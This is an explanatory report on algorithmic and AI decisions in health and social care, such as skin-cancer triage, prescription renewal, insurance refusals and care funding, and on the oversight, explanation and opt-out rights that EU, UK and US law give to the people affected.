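# Override, explanation and opt-out when algorithms make decisions about people in health and social care

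## Which decisions about patients and people in care do algorithms make?

Algorithms in health and social care are computer procedures that use information about a person to produce a result that bears on their care, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a level of funding. Hospitals, insurers, councils and welfare agencies use them, usually because they have more cases than their staff can judge or because they want similar cases to get similar results. Some are machine-learning models, while others are simple scoring rules that a clerk could work through on paper.

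Software makes an automated decision when it sets the outcome, and provides decision support when it only advises a person who remains free to decide otherwise. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer, and the one that built it is its developer. The same program can provide decision support in one hospital and make automated decisions in another, depending on what each deployer has its staff do with the result.

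### Five kinds of decision

Clinical systems are most mature in diagnosis and triage (sorting patients by urgency). UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use, and its guidance covers DERM, a system from the company Skin Analytics. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns the picture to one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. If the lesion has features of more than one class, DERM picks the more serious. Patients whose lesions are labelled benign leave the urgent pathway and receive a message about what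 to watch for. Any case labelled cancer or pre-cancer goes to an NHS dermatologist, who decides what happens next. In May 2026, 25 NHS trusts were using DERM, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). In October it went live across 18 trusts in the South East of England, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*.

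Algorithms began handling prescriptions more recently. In Utah, software from Doctronic handles repeat prescriptions for people with chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity, picks a drug that a clinician has prescribed before, and answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The software then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from starting a new drug, altering a treatment plan or handling controlled substances. Strictly, state and federal law do not let a program renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it would not step in, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready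 to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The first phase of Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request, and this was still the case in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* can give the wrong idea of Doctronic's independence because it described the program as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", though it also said that doctors would check the first 250 in each class of drug.

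Insurers use algorithms to estimate how much care a patient will need, such as how many days in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The algorithms base these estimates on details such as diagnosis, age and physical function. Staff see the estimate before the insurer pays or refuses, and patients and insurers have disputed in court whether those staff make any decision themselves or just follow the estimate.

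Australia uses the Integrated Assessment Tool to set the level of funding an older person gets for home care. An assessor interviews the person at home and enters answers about mobility, memory and daily living. The tool converts these answers into one of eight funding levels, which the assessor can change only in a few listed circumstances.

Child-protection agencies use algorithms to help choose which families to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model turns county records about a family into a risk score. Call-screening staff see the score before they decide whether to send an investigator.

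### From decision support to autonomy

The simplest way to place a system on the scale is to ask when a person sees its result. The Allegheny score is near the decision-support end because staff see it before they choose. Doctronic in its first phase is one step further along, because the software makes a proposal that a clinician must approve before anything goes to the pharmacy.

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the remaining 9%. So in roughly one request out of fifteen, a doctor would have wanted more information before approving a renewal that the software recommended. This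 doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But these are the company's own ratings, and a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), pointed out that nobody had planned an independent evaluation.

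Some software acts alone on some results and refers the rest to a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina. It was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. An operator takes two pictures of each eye, and in under a minute the software returns an instruction either to retest in 12 months or to refer the patient to an eye care professional. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* excludes some patients, including anyone who is pregnant or who reports blurred vision or floaters, so these patients need a clinician.

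Similarly, DERM on its autonomous setting makes the final decision only on benign lesions. There are many lesions it may not assess, including those under hair, on the palms and soles, or around the nails, and about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fall outside its limits. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that a new site consider starting with a "second read", in which a clinician also looks at the case, and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how it runs the service. For patients with black or brown skin, the second read should stay for the whole three-year evidence period because there is little data on these patients. Of the two studies that NICE cites on this point, one had no participants with black skin and the other had 1%.

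NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, a second read by a professional could raise that to around 98%. At the 6% cancer rate, 60 of every 1,000 people assessed would have cancer. A hospital using DERM alone would miss three of them, and one that kept the second read would miss about one. But in a study at two trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed, and nearly all of those lesions must have been harmless, because the proposed discharges included so few cancers.

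More recently, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues presented a study of 8,391 patients on an autonomous skin-cancer pathway at two hospital sites. The software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other without a clinician reviewing their case, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026). Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes during the available follow-up. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because a missed melanoma may take time to become apparent and a cosmetics company's grant partly funded the work.

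A clinician checks the retinal and skin systems' findings of disease, but nobody checks the all-clear results, so the error most likely to go unnoticed is a missed disease. Autonomous prescribing carries a different risk, because the software can approve a drug and the patient can take it home without anyone checking the decision.

Utah has taken this furthest with Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026, including to people who have never had them before. The patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the app scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a doctor reviews them afterwards,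 once a week. After that, a doctor spot-checks at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that to move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors and no missed "hard stops", which are cases the app should send straight to a physician. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that threshold, but the drugs differ and the way of counting probably does too. Some cases go to a physician before any prescription, and patients can message one at any time.

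Even the most automated systems have people overseeing them. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM*, a study comparing NHS skin-cancer pathways, says that its term "autonomous" does not mean an absence of NHS oversight. However, patients no longer have a person look at their case before the result takes effect.

Under data protection law, a decision is solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in it. Involvement is meaningful only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. A doctor who approves 200 renewals an hour may fail that test, as may a careful doctor with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

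### Learned models and fixed rules

DERM is a machine-learning model. Its developers trained it on a large number of pictures of lesions with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers matched the diagnoses. They did not write rules describing what a melanoma looks like. NICE calls DERM a "fixed algorithm", which means only that the model does not keep updating itself once in use.

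People write out a fixed scoring rule in full. An invented rule for home care might give three points if the person cannot wash without help and two if they have fallen in the past year, and put anyone with ten points or more in funding level four. Anyone who has the rule can work out the result by hand and see which answer made the difference.

That is an advantage when someone asks for an explanation, but only if the deployer publishes the rule. Davy, a public policy lecturer, writes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that Australia's health department describes the Integrated Assessment Tool as a rules-based algorithm, not AI, but has not released the classification logic. She thinks it doesn't matter whether a system is AI. She asks whether the people affected can see how it works, whether professionals can use their judgement, and whether anyone has to answer for the result. By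 those criteria, a secret rule that staff must obey is no better than a neural network, and arguably worse than one a doctor is free to ignore.

### Five powers over a decision

"Human oversight" covers at least five separate powers, though people often speak of it as one. A person or an employee can have one of these powers without the others.

| Power | What it is | Who uses it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
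| Opt-out | Refusing assessment by an algorithm | The person | Before the decision |
| Override | Replacing the algorithm's result in one case with one's own decision | A member of staff | Once the result is in, ideally before it takes effect |
| Explanation | An account of how the system reached its result | The person asks, staff answer | Before or after |
| Review or appeal | A fresh look at a decision already made | The person asks, a clinician, official or tribunal looks again | After the decision |
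| Suspension | Stopping the system for everyone, for a time or for good | The deployer or a regulator | At any time |

Joan Ellery, an invented patient, is 67 and white. Her GP refers her for a changing mole on her calf, and the local hospital runs DERM on the autonomous setting.

Before anyone takes a photograph, the hospital should tell her about DERM and ask for her consent, as NHS England recommends. She can opt out at this point and have a dermatologist assess the mole instead. In Thomas's study, 86% of patients agreed to let the software decide.

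Ellery agrees too, and DERM labels the mole benign. Nobody reviews benign results on this pathway, so nobody can override the label. If the hospital had still been doing second reads, a clinician could have kept her on the urgent pathway.

When the result arrives, the patient rings to ask how DERM reached it. Staff can tell her the label, how often DERM is right, and what to do if the mole changes, but it is harder to explain what in her photograph led to the label. That explanation may also be the one that matters to clinicians. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops about an AI system that reads tissue slides. The healthcare professionals who took part cared less about the software's inner workings than about why it had flagged a particular area.

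Ellery's mole keeps changing, so she goes back to her GP and asks for someone to look again, which is an informal review. If a dermatologist then finds a melanoma, the new decision helps her, but the system stays in use for the next patient.

Only suspending DERM would change that. The hospital could suspend it if its monitoring showed that DERM was missing cancers, but she could not. Doctors as a profession may not have that power either. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, and the state declined.

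If Ellery applied for home care in Australia, a trained assessor would visit her at home from the start. But the assessor could seldom change the funding level, and Ellery would have to ask for a review after the decision.

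## What rights does European and British law give against an automated decision?

When Joan Ellery asks her GP to have someone look at her mole again, she is relying on the GP's goodwill. She may also have a legal right to that second look under data protection law, which covers decisions by software in every field from lending to medicine.

The main EU provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept a copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, known as the UK GDPR, and replaced its version of Article 22 in 2026. The EU also has an AI Act, which works more like product safety law and puts duties on the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them.

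### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the leading judgment on it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case. The court held that the article applies only if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

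The hardest word to interpret in Article 22 is "solely", which read literally would let a hospital escape the article by having anyone press a button. *Humans in the lead* (2026), written by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, summarises guidelines in which European data protection authorities rule this out by requiring meaningful human involvement. An Austrian court has since considered what this means in practice. According to Shoosmiths, the court gave an organisation credit for training advisers to make independent assessments, having staff check results routinely, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the people concerned. Those people could also get an independent review.

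A decision to give or refuse someone public resources, such as benefits or housing, has a legal effect, so a decision about publicly funded home care almost certainly does too. A diagnosis has no legal effect by itself. But Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right ...* (2024) that many automated medical decisions are significant enough to count even without a legal effect. She points out that the label on a skin lesion shapes the treatment that follows, whether the label is right or wrong.

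Article 22 reads like a right that a person has to claim. The CJEU held that it is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A hospital that lets software make a significant decision alone is breaking the law unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

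If the decision uses health data, Article 22(4) requires, in addition to an exception, either the person's explicit consent to the use of that data or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. For example, a private clinic whose software accepts or rejects patients for a weight-loss drug may be able to show that the decision is necessary for its contract with the patient, but it still needs one of these two grounds. In one passage van Kolfschooten summarises the rule as requiring an exception plus any valid ground for using health data, but the article accepts only these two.

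Hospitals mostly use health data under Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR, which lets them process it for diagnosis and treatment without asking for explicit consent. This ground covers a doctor reading a scan, or software helping the doctor read it. Article 22(4) does not list it, so a hospital that wants the software to decide alone needs another ground.

Even when an automated decision is lawful, the person can have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) guarantees these safeguards only where the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, but the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include them too. The organisation must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, a duty the court elaborated on in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment.

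These safeguards are weaker than they sound. Van Kolfschooten notes that asking for a human does not entitle a patient to a different outcome, and that nothing in Article 22(3) obliges anyone to act on the patient's point of view. The safeguards also come after the decision, when an insulin pump may already have delivered the wrong dose.

### When a score counts as the decision

A woman known as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

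If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, OQ could not require anyone to explain her score. The lender had made a decision but could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains. A court therefore needs to know how the people who receive a score use it before it can treat the score as a decision.

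Suppose a company sells triage scores to hospitals, and a nurse sees each patient's score and decides who goes on the urgent list. If nurses leave nearly all low-scoring patients off the list, the score has the same effect as SCHUFA's, and the company may be making a decision under Article 22. If they put a third of those patients on the list anyway, it is hard to argue that the score determines the outcome.

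The NHS and Utah are outside the court's reach, but figures from their systems illustrate how the test would work. Clinicians doing second reads overturned nearly half of DERM's proposed discharges, so its label was far from decisive. Doctronic is a harder case because doctors agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, which is closer to "almost all". But careful doctors would also agree most of the time with software that was usually right, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether they were judging for themselves. A court would also want to know how long they spent on each request and what information they had.

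If a council both calculates a care-needs score and acts on it, a judge would probably go straight to whether the council's staff took a meaningful part in the decision. The CJEU was worried about three-party cases, where splitting the work between two companies leaves the person without an explanation. That gap doesn't arise here because the council has all the information.

Van Kolfschooten notes that the court in SCHUFA did not examine how much human involvement is enough, because the scoring before it was plainly automated. She thinks the court's broad approach could apply in medicine, so software that advises on whether a patient can join a clinical trial might count as making a decision. For now, courts would have to settle this case by case.

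### Britain's looser rule and the exception for health data

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, though the law firm Shoosmiths says the courts still take account of European case law.

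| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solely automated" | Not defined in the article; regulators' guidelines supply the "meaningful" test | No meaningful human involvement, taking account of how far profiling produced the decision |
| Decisions without health or other sensitive data | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them | Allowed on nearly any lawful basis, with safeguards |
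| Decisions with health data | One of the three exceptions, plus explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent to all the data used, or a contract or law plus substantial public interest |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment, a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

Profiling here means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or behaviour.

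This loosens the rules for many decisions. Under the old Article 22, a council that wanted software to decide who gets a council tax discount for living alone needed one of the three exceptions. It can now rely on the ordinary ground that it is carrying out a public task, as long as it provides the safeguards.

The council can't do the same with a care-needs score. Whether someone can wash, remember their tablets or get up after a fall is health data, and Article 22B restricts any solely automated decision that rests even partly on it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to its *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, the restriction applies to small amounts of sensitive data and even to data that an organisation only infers.

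The council could ask for explicit consent, but the decision would then have to be based entirely on data that the person had agreed to let it use. If the software also used hospital notes that her consent did not cover, the council could not rely on that consent. Without consent, the council would need to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, or that the law required or authorised it, and would also have to meet a substantial public interest condition. UK law has 23 of these conditions, which the ICO's *What are the substantial public interest conditions?* describes as narrowly drawn. Some require the organisation to justify not asking for consent.

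Councils and hospitals have other grounds for holding this data. One of them, in the ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?*, covers obligations under social security and social protection law. Article 22B doesn't list that ground, so a council can lawfully keep someone's care records without having the right to let software alone make decisions based on them.

So Britain's rule for health and care is still close to the EU's. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the ICO as saying that the Act moved the law from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". That fairly describes the change for the council tax discount, but the prohibition still applies to the care-needs score.

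Ministers could weaken the restriction on health data without amending Article 22B. Article 22D lets them make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that treat a particular kind of human involvement as meaningful. If the regulations counted a nurse's sign-off as meaningful, decisions with a sign-off would no longer be solely automated and the restriction would not apply to them, even if the nurse had looked at very little.

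Ellery's discharge looks like a solely automated decision based on health data. If so, the hospital needed either her explicit consent to the use of her data for this decision, or both a legal authority and a substantial public interest condition. Her agreement to have her mole photographed would not have been enough.

Article 22C would also require the hospital to tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and have a person review it if she asked. She could phone to ask for that review the same day, without waiting for the mole to change again.

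### What this means for councils that provide social care

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

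Councils are working from a draft for now, and the public has even less to rely on. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* says that the 2025 Act's changes are in force, but then describes the old prohibition and its three exceptions as though they still applied to every decision. The ICO plans to update this page.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement is the part staff play in making the decision, and it determines whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply. Intervention is the review a person can ask for afterwards. A council that offers everyone a review has still made a solely automated decision if nobody was involved in making it.

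Human involvement must be active and not tokenistic, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. It must also concern the result. Citing earlier ICO guidance, Shoosmiths explains that a decision is no less automated if a person only determines the input.

If an English council used a tool like Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, and the assessor entered the answers but had no power to change the funding level, the decision would probably still be solely automated. This would be so even if she had spent two hours at the person's home asking good questions.

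To change that, the council would have to show her the proposed level before it took effect, give her time to compare it with what she saw, and let her choose a different one. Shoosmiths suggests that this kind of involvement may be the safest course for organisations using health data. It also takes staff time, and the council may have bought the software to save that time.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that many organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine British law using examples from lending and criminal justice. They warn that laws relying on human involvement may be inadequate if that involvement does not protect people in practice.

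People can still object to the council's use of their data when a human takes part in the decision. Article 21 of the UK GDPR gives them this right if the council relies on its public task as the ground for using the data. The council must then stop using it unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. Shoosmiths argues that someone has to consider each objection, so people can get a form of human review even when the software only advises.

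Equality law also limits what a council can leave to its supplier. In a 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the manufacturer cited commercial confidentiality and refused to reveal details that would have allowed testing for bias. The Court of Appeal held that the manufacturer's confidentiality did not enable a public authority to meet its own equality duty. A council that buys a care-needs scoring system whose workings are secret could face the same problem.

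A recital to the GDPR says that decisions about children should not be solely automated, though recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding. Shoosmiths reads this one as leaving room for exceptions in the child's best interests. A British council would still find it very hard to justify letting a score like Allegheny County's trigger an investigation without a human decision.

In 2023 the ICO looked at how public bodies used automated decision-making for benefits and housing and found no current concerns, largely because it detected no decisions made without human involvement. Under the new rules, councils have less legal reason to keep a human involved, except where they use health or other sensitive data.

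### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and on deployers. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one, as with many medical devices, or because Annex III to the Act lists its use.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Oversight duties start | Article 86 explanation |
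|---|---|---|---|
| AI that reads skin lesions or retinas | Medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| AI that decides who qualifies for public care or benefits | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| AI for emergency patient triage | Annex III, and perhaps a medical device too | 2 December 2027 under Annex III | Probably |

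Most high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act may not apply to a simple scoring rule. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably includes a points system for home care. Data protection law isn't limited to AI. The ICO's *What is ADM* says the British rules can apply to software with no AI or complex algorithms, and Article 22 of the EU GDPR doesn't mention AI.

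Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and monitor them, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and to monitor how the system performs. If an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using the system.

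Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require human oversight in proportion to the risk, but they do not require a person to look at every case. A hospital might satisfy them by checking samples and watching error rates while the software discharged patients on its own, but it could still be breaking Article 22 of the GDPR.

People affected by a decision could use Article 86 of the AI Act directly. It gives them a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the decision with the system's help. The article covers only Annex III systems, which excludes most medical devices. Van Kolfschooten writes that it explicitly excludes decisions made with AI medical devices, but the article doesn't name them. Its start date is less clear, because it is in a different chapter from the duties that the Omnibus postponed. The right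 would be hard to use before the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

This leaves a gap in areas where hospitals use a lot of AI. If a radiologist reads a scan with the help of AI software and makes up her own mind, Article 22 doesn't apply because the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 86 doesn't apply because the software is a medical device. The patient has to rely on national rules about informed consent, and van Kolfschooten says it is unclear whether those rules require health professionals to mention the AI at every step.

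In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Omnibus on AI did not make this change, which is in a separate bill and was probably still a proposal in October 2026. It would matter less to patients than to borrowers, because the Commission did not propose removing the extra requirement for health data.

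### Can Article 22 supply a patient's right?

All EU countries protect patients' autonomy, medical data and physical integrity. Van Kolfschooten argues that none of these protections gives patients a specific right against automated medical decisions. She finds no such right in the AI Act or the EU's rules on sharing health records either. Of the three protections, physical integrity comes closest, because it lets a patient refuse surgery by an autonomous robot. But it doesn't oblige the hospital to provide a human surgeon, so a patient who refuses may go without the operation.

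She proposes interpreting Article 22 in the light of patients' rights, and wants conditions on automated medical decisions rather than a ban. Data protection law has practical advantages here because every EU country has a regulator that can enforce it, and organisations must give people workable ways to exercise their rights. In her example, an AI insulin system could record whether food or exercise led to a particular dose, and the patient could ask it for more information.

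The consent exception helps her argument more than she acknowledges. She worries that patients can't consent freely because they depend on the people treating them, and she notes that the GDPR, unlike health law, does not require access to an alternative treatment. But she also notes that consent under the GDPR requires a real choice, and a hospital that offers no alternative to the software would struggle to show that patients had one. If the hospital relies on consent, it may have to let patients choose a human decision instead, which is close to the right she is looking for.

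The exception for national law is a bigger problem for the patient. A parliament can authorise automated decisions with health data if there is a substantial public interest and the law is proportionate and includes safeguards. The patient can then ask for a human review, but she has no right under Article 22 to refuse the automated decision. The CJEU requires any such law to respect the GDPR's basic principles too, including fairness and accuracy. Even so, the right to refuse an automated decision is weaker than the right to refuse an operation, because a parliament can remove it in this way.

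Van Kolfschooten also says that the GDPR gives patients no right to a human decision instead of an automated one. This is true when an exception applies, but otherwise the automated decision is unlawful and the hospital must have a person make it, even if the patient doesn't ask.

Van Kolfschooten's reading of Article 22 is least useful to patients whose doctors use AI as decision support. The article does not apply if the doctor takes a real part in the decision, so a patient who simply doesn't want AI involved has no claim. She accepts that much depends on how far health professionals rely on the software, and cites research on automation bias to argue that some rely on it too much. But patients would need evidence about how their own hospital made the decision, and they may not know that it used AI.

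## Who must decide when an algorithm recommends refusing cover for treatment?

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Who must decide on a refusal of cover depends on how the patient is insured and on whether the insurer's reason is medical.

In prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer before treatment to confirm that it will pay. Traditional Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Its approval is only a "provisional affirmation" (Federal Register, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services*, 2025), and the doctor still has to submit a claim afterwards. In claims review, the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay the bill and how much. Insurers can also review care that is still going on, for example to decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing home.

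Algorithms can be used at any of these points. Some approve simple requests by working through a decision tree, while others match billing codes or predict how long a patient will need care. Of 93 insurers surveyed in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Doctors' offices also use AI to write the requests, and patients use it to write appeals.

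Few people object when software approves a treatment. The rules are mostly about refusals, especially those made on the ground that a treatment isn't medically necessary.

### Where the law requires a clinician

| Type of cover | Who must decide on a medical refusal |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans that replace traditional Medicare) | A health care professional must review it, and any algorithm must take account of the individual patient |
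| Traditional Medicare, for services in the WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician working for a private contractor |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | "An individual" with appropriate expertise |
| Insurance that a state regulates | Depends on the state, but often a licensed clinician |
| Employer plans that pay their own claims | No rule specific to AI, but the review must be "full and fair" |

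The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, adopted the Medicare Advantage rule in 2023 and clarified it in 2024. KFF explains that a plan may not decide medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. A plan may use software to predict that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, but it can't stop paying on day 17 because of the prediction alone and must first find out whether she can walk yet.

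The rule doesn't specify how long the professional must spend on the case, and the refusal letter may not show whether they did more than approve the algorithm's prediction.

California's SB 1120, enacted in September 2024, is stricter about what the software may do. Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026) reports that a qualified practitioner must review decisions on medical necessity. The statute bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care for reasons that are even partly medical. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, can do that, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history.

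Suppose a Californian with back pain needs a spinal injection, and his insurer's software finds no record that he has tried physiotherapy. The software could have approved the injection by itself if it had found a record, but without one, SB 1120 requires it to pass the request to a doctor. She might notice that he had physiotherapy at another clinic. But she might also trust the software's summary and miss this, and the law can do little to prevent that.

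By May 2026, at least 14 states and the District of Columbia had laws that allow only a clinician to refuse cover on medical grounds, according to a count from Holland & Knight's tracker. Only five of those states (Alabama, California, Illinois, Nebraska and Washington) mention AI or automated processes in their laws. The other laws, including Arkansas's from 2017 and Kentucky's from 2019, still bar software from refusing cover alone, because a clinician must make the decision. The total for late 2026 is probably higher, because nearly every state legislature was still debating AI bills in the spring.

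Some states require more than a clinician's decision. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time. Washington's 2026 law makes insurers report the percentage of their refusals made with help from AI, a figure that would be useful everywhere.

Most Americans with insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and a federal law called ERISA would probably override these state AI laws for those plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but regulators have not explained what that means when software reviews the claim. The state laws may also leave out administrative refusals, such as a finding that the plan excludes a service altogether.

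Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical refusals, but the pledge is voluntary. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. KFF leaves open whether such an override would affect protections like California's.

### WISeR pays contractors for refusals

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 CMS lengthened the list in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests.

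The pilot covers services that CMS regards as prone to waste or fraud, including nerve stimulator implants, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, steroid injections into the spine, and skin substitutes for wounds. It excludes emergency care and services provided only to hospital inpatients. CMS had reason to worry about skin substitutes. Average Medicare spending each time a patient received one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in the Financial Express article *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

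A doctor can ask for authorization first, or treat the patient and let the contractor check the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor should normally answer a request within three days, or two if it is urgent. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says a human clinician must review every refusal. The contractors employ these clinicians, according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the relevant specialty.

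WISeR's payment method is more unusual than its review process. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how much a contractor earns for each refused request:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area for the service and most of what doctors billed with it. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's scores.

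For a service with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%, a contractor earns $900 for a refusal if it has top scores and $810 if it has the worst scores, but nothing for an approval in either case.

CMS argues that the model discourages wrong refusals. The contractor gets nothing if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and succeeds, and must repay the money if a later appeal succeeds. It also pays for handling resubmissions. CMS audits the contractor's decisions and can remove it for inaccuracy. Most of these deterrents work only if somebody contests the refusal. If the patient gives up, the contractor earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one unless an audit catches it, and even then the quality penalty is at most 10%.

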